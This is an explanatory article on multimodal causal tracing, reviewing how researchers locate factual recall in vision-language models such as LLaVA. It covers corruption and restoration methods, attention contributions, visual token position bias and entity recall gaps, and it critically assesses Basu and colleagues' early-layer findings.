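# Multimodal causal tracing: locating factual knowledge in vision-language models

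## Tracing facts in text-only models, and what an image changes

Multimodal causal tracing is a method for finding which layers of a vision-language model supply a fact when the model answers a question about a picture. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and produces text. Given a photograph of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, and the question "Which city is this building located in?", a good VLM will answer "Seattle". The question doesn't contain that word, and unless the photograph happens to show it, on a street sign for example, the answer has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training.

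Basu, Grayson and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research introduced multimodal causal tracing in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), and applied it to two open models, LLaVA and multi-modal Phi-2. Earlier work had examined where text-only language models store facts, and they wanted to know whether the findings still held when the input included an image. They asked which layers supply a fact, and how information travels from the image to those layers and then to the answer. Their main conclusion was that LLaVA draws on its first four layers, which are earlier than the layers used by the text-only model it is built on. Later experiments have put that conclusion in doubt, and understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of the earlier text-only work.

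### Positions, layers and visual tokens

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. One can picture the computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other, and a vector (the hidden state) at every crossing. Each layer does two things at each position. Its self-attention layer brings in information from that position and earlier ones; its MLP layer, a small two-step neural network, works on that position alone. Both add their output to what is already there:

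$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. The state after the final layer is therefore the original embedding plus the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next word only from the final layer's state at the last position, so information computed at the word "Needle" can affect the answer only if an attention layer moves it to the last position.

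A VLM of the LLaVA type adds two parts in front of the language model, which is known as the backbone. A vision encoder, typically CLIP, turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a projection layer maps those vectors into the backbone's word embedding space. The backbone receives the resulting visual tokens alongside the tokens of the question. LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 visual tokens for a picture and multi-modal Phi-2 produces 729, while the question about the Space Needle has perhaps a dozen tokens. The same layers process both kinds of token, and the same running sum applies. Some other VLMs feed the encoder's output into the backbone through additional cross-attention layers, and developers train native models on images and text together from the start. Basu and colleagues studied only the projection type.

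### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which combinations of token position and layer matter when a model recalls a fact. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

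1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The rest of the prompt stays intact. The model no longer has a usable name to work from, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
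3. In the restored run the noise stays, but at one chosen position and layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the original answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run:

$$IE = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

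If restoring one clean vector brings "Seattle" back while the states around it still come from a garbled name, that vector carried much of the information needed for the answer. The informative results are in the middle of the grid, because those at the two ends are trivial. Restoring the top-layer state at the last position recovers the answer completely, since the model computes the answer from it, and restoring the embeddings of the whole subject just undoes the noise.

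The noise can nearly eliminate the probability of the correct answer on a single prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a near-identical Space Needle prompt on GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. Meng and colleagues measured a smaller average effect in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the mean probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points on average, nearly half.

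To see which part of the layer was responsible, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time (later work calls this number the window size). At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention had its largest effect at the final token of the prompt, around layer 32. The traces therefore showed two sites: the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, and later attention layers at the point where the model produces its answer. The later site surprised nobody, but the earlier one was new and a little odd, because GPT-2 XL reads from left to right. At "Needle" the model has not yet reached the words "is in downtown", yet much of what it needs for "Seattle" is apparently in place.

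A further test strengthened the case for the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, so the clean state could not act through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. The middle MLP layers therefore have to process the clean name before it can have much effect, and after that its effect no longer depends on them.

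From this they proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. These outputs would add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers would copy the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could equally well store any given fact. This storage hypothesis is why people often describe MLP layers as a store of facts.

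The measurements are solid but less precise than the hypothesis. A ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model, and averages over 1,000 facts hide a lot of variation among them. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. The result also depends on adding enough noise to the embeddings. With noise at one standard deviation of the embeddings instead of three, the total effect was so small that the contribution of any single state was hard to make out.

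The pattern has held up in other text models. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, known as MEMIT after its editing method, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-J and found a critical band of MLP layers, 3 to 8, at the subject's last token. In their account, each MLP layer in the band adds its share to the residual stream, and later attention layers read the total. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually in the same model, many peaked outside this band, in the first three layers or around layers 16 to 20.

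Qwen, a family of Chinese models, departs most clearly from this pattern. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found that in Qwen-based ones the earliest attention layers had larger restoration effects than the MLP layers. However, severing the most influential MLP layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B removed about 84% of the effect, while severing the most influential attention layer removed only 8%. They explained the difference by attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer. It is safer to conclude that attention in Qwen works alongside the MLP layers rather than replacing them. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, similarly found both of the original sites in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. Newer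 mixture-of-experts models also complicate what counts as a layer, because each MLP layer consists of many small networks, only a few of which process any given token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, found one such network that accounted for about half of a layer's effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B but could not single one out in Mixtral.

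### When the subject is in the picture

All of these experiments rely on the text naming the subject, so the experimenter knows which tokens to corrupt and where the name ends. In the question about the photograph, the closest equivalent is "this building", which could refer to any building. The information that identifies it as the Space Needle is spread somewhere across 576 visual tokens, none of which marks the end of the subject. Basu and colleagues found that adding noise to so many tokens did too much damage for restoration to repair, so they replaced words in the question instead.

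An image also adds a step to the model's task. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, describe a two-hop problem in which the model must first identify the Space Needle from the image and only then recall where it stands. The order matters because a model goes through its layers once, from bottom to top. When the backbone receives the words "Space Needle", the input is familiar from the start, so the early MLP layers can respond to it. Visual tokens come to resemble the backbone's own representations of words only gradually, with depth. If the tower becomes identifiable halfway through the layers, the early MLP layers have already run and can't use its identity to recall the location.

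If that account is right, VLMs should be worse at recalling facts than their backbones, even about things they recognise. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 VLMs on questions about pictured entities. They first asked each model to name the entity and discarded the question if it answered wrongly. They then compared its answers to 1,000 of the remaining questions with those of its text-only backbone, which was given the name as text. Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse than their backbones. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly against 30% for its backbone, and the 13B version 28% against 44%. The exceptions were two Gemma 3 models, which are native and showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 53% against 49%, perhaps because of its very long multimodal training.

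LLaVA's developers also retrained the backbone when they added vision, so some of the gap could be ordinary forgetting. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this issue by staying within the VLM and varying only how the question referred to the entity. Having to rely on the image instead of the name roughly halved factual recall, so the image itself is a large part of the problem.

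Basu and colleagues found that the MLP layers that mattered were earlier in LLaVA-7B (layers 1 to 4) than in its language backbone (layers 4 to 7). This is puzzling because a VLM has to recognize what an image shows before it can recall a fact about it, so it ought to recall the fact later than its backbone does, or fail to recall it. Either recognition is largely finished before the backbone starts processing, or the trace in the VLM picks up something other than the recall of the fact.

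### Three meanings of "locating"

Locating a fact is difficult partly because "locating" can mean three things, and researchers often switch between them without saying so. It can mean finding the weights that store a fact, such as where the Space Needle is, so that removing them would remove the fact from the model. It can mean finding the positions and layers at which the model's computation carries the fact or depends on it. Or it can mean finding weights that an engineer could change to make the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is.

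Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so it gives direct evidence only about the model's computation, and any conclusion about the weights is an inference. Restoring a state can show that it is sufficient to recover the answer, but showing that it is necessary requires a severing test. An MLP layer with a large effect may store the fact, or it may pass on or sharpen information from lower layers. Lu and colleagues explicitly state that their effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

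Meng and colleagues tested the tracing results by editing the model. They changed a single MLP weight matrix so that the model gave a new answer, and found that edits in the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts. They took the match with the traces as confirmation, but they had compared only averages across facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison for each fact separately in GPT-J and found that edits did not work better at layers where tracing gave that fact a large effect. At layer 6, the default for this kind of edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1%.

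The reason seems to be that editing works at most layers. Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where the trace showed little sign of the fact. They suggest that a change in one layer can override what the others contribute, and write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still consider tracing informative about where a computation carries a fact, but not about where to edit. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out, and the best ones overlapped with the traced site but did not match it.

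## Running the trace: questions, corruption and restoration

MultiModalCausalTrace, developed by Basu and colleagues, uses the same clean, corrupted and restored runs as the text-only method. To adapt the method to pictures, they also needed visual questions in which they knew which words to corrupt, and a kind of corruption that a restored layer could undo.

### Questions with marked constraints

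In earlier work on text-only models, a constraint is a set of words in the question that the answer has to satisfy, such as "Space Needle" in "What city is the Space Needle in?" Basu and colleagues extended the idea to questions about images. A visual constraint is a set of words that refers to something in the image, and a text constraint narrows the answer further. For example, a question about a picture of Christopher Nolan might ask for a film that "this director" made in 2006. Here "this director" is the visual constraint and the year is the text constraint. Most of their questions have only a visual constraint.

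Basu and colleagues' dataset, VQA-Constraints, has three parts. OK-VQA is an existing set of general-knowledge questions about photographs. The other two parts began as text-only questions. Multimodal Known comes from the facts that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, and Multimodal Movies comes from a set of questions about films. For these two, Basu and colleagues replaced each name with a phrase such as "this building", downloaded a picture of the named thing through the Bing search engine and checked that the picture was correct.

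| Part | Visual constraint only | Visual and text constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | about 5,000 | 150 | "What fruits come from these trees?" |
| Multimodal Movies | about 1,500 | 500 | "Name a movie directed by this director?" |
| Multimodal Known | about 1,200 | none | "This building is located in which city?" |

To mark the constraints in OK-VQA and Multimodal Known, the researchers annotated 100 questions from each by hand and gave these to GPT-4 as examples. GPT-4 annotated the rest, and the researchers checked its annotations and corrected the mistakes. The film questions follow a template, so they needed no annotation.

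Basu and colleagues report 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint, plus 650 with both kinds, but the three parts add up to about 7,700 and their description doesn't account for the other 2,000. In the abstract of the conference version, they promise to release the dataset and code publicly. No repository is easy to find, so anyone repeating the work will probably have to rebuild the questions from the three sources.

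Some of the questions are also poorly suited to studying factual recall. "What flavor is this pastry?" depends more on looking than on recalling a fact, and "The capital of this city is in?" makes little sense. The film question has many right answers, but this isn't a problem because the trace follows whatever answer the model gave in the clean run. The trace therefore works just as well on a wrong answer, so an experimenter who wants to study facts should first discard the questions that the model gets wrong.

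### Corrupting the question

Basu and colleagues first tried the method used for text-only models. They added Gaussian noise to LLaVA's 576 visual tokens and to the words of the visual constraint, then restored layers from the clean run. On average across Multimodal Known and Multimodal Movies, restoring MLP or attention layers did not recover the answer, even when they restored ten adjacent layers together. They attributed this failure to the amount of noise, since a text-only trace corrupts only a few tokens.

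*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) suggests another possible cause. In its experiments on pictures that conflict with what a model expects, patching only the last token left 90 to 98% of VLM outputs unchanged, while patching the whole sequence changed most of them. If information about the picture is spread over hundreds of tokens, restoring one position at a time may return too little of it, even if the noise is mild.

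They solved this by keeping the picture and replacing the visual constraint with other words. "Which city is this building located in?" becomes "Which city is Taj Mahal located in?", still with the photograph of the Space Needle. The model no longer needs the picture to answer, so the probability of "Seattle" should drop. If the question also has a text constraint, the experimenter can replace those words too or add noise to them, since there are only a few. The new question has to make sense, and the replacement should ideally have as many tokens as the original, because restoration copies activations from one run to the same positions in the other.

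### Restoring layers

In the third run, the experimenter copies the clean output of an MLP or attention layer into the corrupted run at one token position and layer, then repeats this for every combination of position and layer. The indirect effect for each combination is again the restored probability of the original answer minus the corrupted probability. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) give example numbers for both kinds of corruption in their talk slides, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models*.

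The Seattle example uses noise as the corruption. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run. Restoring one layer raises it to 0.04, an indirect effect of 0.02, so that layer contributes almost nothing. Restoring another raises it to 0.89, an indirect effect of 0.87, so that layer would count as causal. The 0.89 is only illustrative, because no such layer appeared in the actual noise traces.

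The Antarctica example uses word replacement. The picture shows Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, and "Paris city" replaces "this place" in the question. The probability of "Antarctica" falls from 0.86 to 0.003. A layer that restored the answer completely would therefore have an indirect effect of 0.857.

### The layers found

Word replacement produced clear traces. In LLaVA-7B, MLP layers 1 to 4 had large effects at the position of the visual constraint, and restoring a single layer could be enough. A window of three layers gave consistent results across all three parts of the dataset. Restoring a single early attention layer also had an effect, but a weaker one. Basu and colleagues show similar individual examples for multi-modal Phi-2, although they label one of its six attention traces "No causal layer".

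Questions with two constraints gave different results. When Basu and colleagues traced the text constraint (such as "2006"), they had to restore at least six layers together to see any effect, and the effects appeared in both early and middle layers. They concluded that satisfying two constraints requires more of the model's stored knowledge. It may also matter that a text constraint, unlike "this building", carries its information in the words themselves, as a name does in a text-only question.

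The most useful experiment is the text-only control, in which Basu and colleagues ran the original Known questions, with the names spelled out, through Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's language backbone. The effects appeared in MLP layers 4 to 7, and only with a window of at least five layers. The highest restored probability was 0.39, compared with 0.86 in LLaVA. They concluded that a VLM retrieves facts from earlier layers than a text-only model and uses less parametric memory (knowledge held in the weights) to do so.

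The difference in depth is small, as both models have 32 layers and the band moves down by about three. The language model's layers 4 to 7 are also near the bottom, and Basu and colleagues label them "early" in their own slides, although they contrast the early layers of VLMs with the middle layers of language models. A five-layer window also blurs the position, since a window centred on layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6, which overlap with the band in LLaVA.

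The conclusion about memory is less well supported. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured the effect of a group of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL by restoring the layers together, and by restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. They suggested that the layers in a window may do something jointly that none does alone, or that a wide window may simply keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Vicuna could need a wider window for either reason, but only the first concerns how widely the model stores a fact. The 0.39 is also hard to interpret, because Basu and colleagues do not give Vicuna's clean probability beside it.

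### What an early layer restores

The corruption changes the words but leaves the picture intact, which is a more serious problem for reading the trace as a map of where LLaVA recalls facts. LLaVA's usual prompt puts the image before the question, and a token can draw only on earlier positions. The hidden states of all 576 visual tokens are therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing. Later tokens can still attend to the photograph of the Space Needle at every layer.

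If restoring an early MLP layer at "this building" brings back "Seattle", that layer may have recalled the tower's location. Or its output may only mark the phrase as a reference to the picture, which lets later layers identify the tower and recall the city. The indirect effect would be equally large in both cases, but the second explanation fits better with the problem described earlier, that a model has to recognise a building before it can recall anything about it.

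An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using a different donor picture. They would ask the same question about a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, save the early MLP outputs at "this building", and insert them into the corrupted Space Needle run. The model should move towards "Paris" if those outputs carry the recalled fact, and answer "Seattle" if they carry only a reference to whatever the picture shows. Basu and colleagues report no test of this kind.

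Zhang and Nanda give more general reasons for caution. They corrupted 145 pairs of factual prompts either by adding noise to the subject or by replacing it with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that barely appeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend replacement where possible.

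Basu and colleagues corrupt the input without noise, but their replacement differs from swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, which changes the subject and keeps the task the same. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" also turns a question about a picture into one that the model can answer from the text alone. The trace may reflect either the change of subject or the change of task.

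The choice of words to corrupt also affects which information a trace follows, as another of Zhang and Nanda's experiments shows. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) are known to copy the answer to the end. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", their traces missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

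Effects in the lowest layers need careful interpretation. Zhang and Nanda disregarded the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. The layers that Basu and colleagues call causal in LLaVA are also at the very bottom of the network, though LLaVA has a different backbone and may not behave the same way.

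The text-only control partly addresses this objection. If early layers dominated every trace of this kind, they should also have dominated in Vicuna, but there the effects began at about layer 4. So the result in LLaVA is probably not just a general quirk of the backbone's first layers. But the control does not rule out that the trace reflects the reference to the picture. The corrupted words in Vicuna are a name, which the model has to process before it can recall anything, while those in LLaVA are a phrase referring to the picture, which a model might well register sooner. This explanation therefore predicts the same shift to earlier layers. The two models also differ in more than the presence of an image, because LLaVA's training changed the backbone's weights.

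A closer control would give Vicuna a text prompt in which "this building" refers back to a named building: "The building is the Space Needle. Which city is this building located in?" The experimenter would then replace only "this building". If the effects moved down to layers 1 to 4 without any image, the shift in LLaVA would have little to do with vision.

### Corrupting the picture instead

Before Basu and colleagues' work, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) kept the question fixed and corrupted the image in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used BLIP, an older VLM in which a question encoder reads the image through cross-attention and passes its result to an answer decoder. They applied noise to all 577 vectors representing the image and asked about colours, the kind of question BLIP answered best. They tried noise factors from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because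 too little noise made restoration trivial and too much made it impossible.

Restoration had much effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues thought that BLIP might process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers might override states restored in earlier layers. Overriding seems likely because cross-attention brings the corrupted image back in at each layer above the restored one.

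Noise itself may also have distorted the result. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used pairs of natural images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model chose between two answers named in the question. They also corrupted the text by replacing both answer options. In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the image pointed to middle MLP layers, and changing the text to early and middle ones. Gaussian noise on the image highlighted only the last layer, much as Palit and colleagues had found. *V-SEAM* (2025) similarly edits the objects, attributes or relations in a picture before patching.

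This comparison bears on the dispute about LLaVA. When the experimenters changed words instead of pictures, keeping the model and tasks the same, the trace moved to earlier layers, as would be expected if the early layers Basu and colleagues found partly reflect their choice of corruption. The evidence is indirect, though, because choosing between "puppy" and "goat" requires recognition but no stored fact about either animal.

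Noise on images can still produce informative traces. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added it to the whole picture and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was present, using 500 photographs. They restored whole groups of tokens at a time, for example all the visual tokens covering the object, and measured the share of the lost probability that came back:

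$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This recovery rate makes it easier to compare models with different clean probabilities. In the Seattle example, a restored probability of 0.89 gives a recovery rate of 0.87/0.90, or about 97%.

Li and colleagues found strong effects from attention at the last token in the middle layers. In the MLP layers, the important position shifted with depth, from the object's visual tokens in the early layers to the word for the object in the middle layers and the last token in the deep layers. Basu and colleagues' corruption cannot produce any effect at the visual tokens, so it could not have shown the early MLP effect. But answering "yes" to a question about a visible object again requires no stored fact. Tracing the Space Needle's location this way would require replacing its photograph with one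 of another building while asking the same question about the building's city. Venhoff and colleagues did study questions about pictured entities, and concluded that LLaVA fails to use its backbone's early MLP layers for recall.

An experimenter who corrupts the image also has to decide which visual tokens to restore, and the tokens covering the described object may not be the best ones. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, ran their traces inside the vision encoder instead of the backbone. In CLIP, they added noise to the image, restored one token at one layer, and measured how far the match between the image and a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt" recovered. They then compared each token's effect with how much its patch overlapped the box around the described object. Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. It stayed below 0.1 in six larger VLMs,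 including LLaVA-1.5, with either noise or blur.

Their overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area of patch and box, so even a small patch lying entirely inside a large box gets a low score. One influential token scored 0.049, about what a patch inside a box twenty times its size would get. But several other influential tokens had no overlap with the object, so restoring only the patches that show the Space Needle could miss some of the information that identifies it.

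## Following the information from the image to the answer

Before LLaVA can answer "Seattle", self-attention has to carry information about the photograph from the visual tokens to the words of the question, and then from those words to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Basu and colleagues followed both steps by measuring attention contributions. Other researchers have since blocked or altered the same routes, and most of their results place the decisive transfer well above layers 1 to 4.

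### Attention contributions

An attention contribution is the vector that one token position adds to another through self-attention in a given layer. For a source position $j$, a target position $i$ and a layer $l$ it is

$$a_{ij}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ij}^{(l,k)}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\, W_V^{(l,k)}\, W_O^{(l,k)}$$

The sum runs over the layer's $K$ attention heads. $A_{ij}^{(l,k)}$ is the attention weight, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$ in head $k$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the hidden state at $j$ into the vector that the head passes on. The contributions from all source positions add up to the attention output $a_i^{(l)}$ in the running sum introduced earlier, so the length of each contribution shows roughly how much of that output came from the corresponding token.

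This is a measurement on an ordinary run, not a causal intervention. A large vector may have little effect on later layers, or other contributions may cancel it, and a small vector can still change the answer if it points in the right direction. To show that the answer depends on a connection, an experimenter has to cut it and run the model again.

For the first step, Basu and colleagues measured how much each visual token contributed to the last token of the visual constraint ("building" in "this building"). In all three parts of their dataset, the largest contributions came from visual tokens 540 to 576 in the first self-attention layer. They guessed that these late tokens might summarise the image information relevant to the question, and left the idea for future work.

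For the second step, Basu and colleagues measured the contributions from "building" to the last token of the question. The contributions were largest in layers 16 and 17, halfway up the network. They found it counter-intuitive that information retrieved by layer 4 would move to the last token so late. But the GPT-2 XL traces showed a similar delay, so the delay alone isn't evidence against early retrieval.

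The contributions in layers 16 and 17 also tended to be larger when LLaVA answered correctly. Basu and colleagues averaged the two and tested how well the average separated right answers from wrong ones on Multimodal Known. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The attention contributions reached 0.63, while the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) reached 0.76. Basu and colleagues suggest using the contributions as an early warning, because they are available halfway through the run. At 0.63, though, a wrong answer would score higher than a correct one in more than a third of pairs.

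### Do the late visual tokens summarise the image?

LLaVA-1.5 divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and makes one token from each, as Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) describe in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. The backbone receives the tokens row by row, so the last 36 cover the bottom row and the right half of the row above. In a photograph of the Space Needle, those patches would probably show the ground. They may even be blank, because LLaVA-1.5 normally pads pictures to a square. For a landscape photograph in the common 3:2 format, padding fills the bottom four rows of the grid.

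The guess that the last visual tokens hold a summary also fits poorly with how the model works. The vision encoder never receives the question, and the question follows the picture in LLaVA's usual prompt, so the visual tokens can't depend on the question. They could still hold a general summary of the picture, but the first self-attention layer receives them straight from the projection layer, before the backbone can gather information in the last ones. CLIP would have to put the summary there, and in CLIP every patch can attend to every other, so the last patches have no special role.

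Position bias is a simpler explanation. Language models often give more attention to nearby tokens regardless of their content, and the tokens from the bottom of the picture are closest to the question. Much of the evidence comes from research on pruning, which discards some visual tokens to save computation. Many pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention, so a bias in attention directly harms these methods.

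In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 image-text pairs through LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's attention was biased towards late visual tokens from the first layer, most strongly in the lower layers. They then kept only a quarter of the visual tokens at a time. In the lower layers, the model performed best with tokens from the centre of the image, although the late tokens received the most attention.

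*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias by fitting an exponential curve to the attention that LLaVA-1.5 gave to each visual token. For the attention scores used by the pruning method FastV, the curves imply that the last visual token received 2 to 2.6 times as much attention as the first, depending on the benchmark. Blank padding also received unusually high attention.

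The same pattern appears across very different tasks. *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports almost identical attention patterns within a layer for samples from unrelated tasks, with higher attention at the end of the image. This is consistent with Basu and colleagues finding the same late tokens in all three parts of their dataset. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same preference over 8,910 samples and suggests it may be why some attention-based pruning methods do worse than choosing tokens at random.

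Researchers disagree about the cause of this bias. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, blame rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way of encoding token order that tends to weaken attention over long distances. They studied a LLaVA-type model built from a different vision encoder and Llama 2. When they kept only the quarter of visual tokens with the highest attention after layer 3, those tokens lay on average 80.7% of the way down the picture. Removing RoPE from the attention scores greatly improved their pruning. *ASAP* (2026) also attributes the bias to RoPE. But when Zhao and colleagues removed RoPE from FastV's scores, average accuracy over ten benchmarks fell slightly, from 59.6 to 58.4. They think the way language models learn from text also plays a part.

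Position bias is the more likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The pruning studies mostly measured attention weights at the last text token, while Basu and colleagues measured contributions to a different word. A token's contribution depends on the vector it passes on as well as its attention weight, so a blank patch may receive a lot of attention and still contribute little.

The bottom of the picture is also of some use. When Endo and colleagues pruned three quarters of the image tokens, mostly from the top, the model's accuracy on VQAv2, which asks general questions about images, fell by only 7.9%. On tasks that required locating an object, it fell by 86 to 91%. They concluded that many benchmarks require little detailed vision. Another possible explanation is that the bottom patches carry some information about the whole scene, because CLIP mixes information between patches.

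Recognising an object seems to depend mainly on the tokens that cover it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens with an average vector and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the objects in the picture. Replacing the tokens over an object, about 8% of the total, reduced the rate at which the model named it from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 56.6%. Replacing tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers believe store information about the whole image, did not lower accuracy. A similar experiment could test Basu and colleagues' guess directly, by replacing tokens 540 to 576 and checking whether LLaVA still answers "Seattle".

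### When the picture reaches the question

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another in chosen layers. If the probability of the answer then falls, the model was using that connection. The paper tests four LLaVA models on roughly 5,500 questions about visible objects, blocking attention in nine adjacent layers at a time.

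In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the question from attending to the picture around layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six question types. The first drop came mainly from image patches that did not contain the relevant objects, and the second from patches that did. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that the lower layers transfer general information about the scene and later layers add details of the relevant objects.

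Blocking the last position from attending to the question mattered mostly in the middle layers, which agrees with the activity Basu and colleagues saw in layers 16 and 17. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the image made little difference, so the image affects the answer mainly through the words of the question.

These results support the idea that information moves early from the picture to the question, but suggest that this information is mostly general. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model size that Basu and colleagues traced, the early flow from the surrounding patches was weaker. The experiment can't show exactly which layers make the transfer, since a nine-layer block centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8. The questions also required no stored facts; a typical one asked whether a door was to the right or left of a bed.

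Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found that the middle layers matter for identifying objects. They erased an object from each of 50 photographs and filled the gap with background. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the original photograph into the run with the edited one. In LLaVA, most of the heads that helped restore the correct response were in layers 11 to 16.

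### Naming an entity and recalling facts about it

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied factual recall more directly in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. Their dataset, PopVQA, contains pictures of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each. For each model, they kept only the entities it could name from the picture. They then asked each question twice, once with the picture and once with the entity's name in the text.

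| Model | Entities it could name | Accuracy from picture | Accuracy from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The same VLM gave both answers, so forgetting during visual training can't explain the gap. When asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, the models often gave the pictured person's own name. Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that recognition had finished too late, leaving too few layers to recall the fact.

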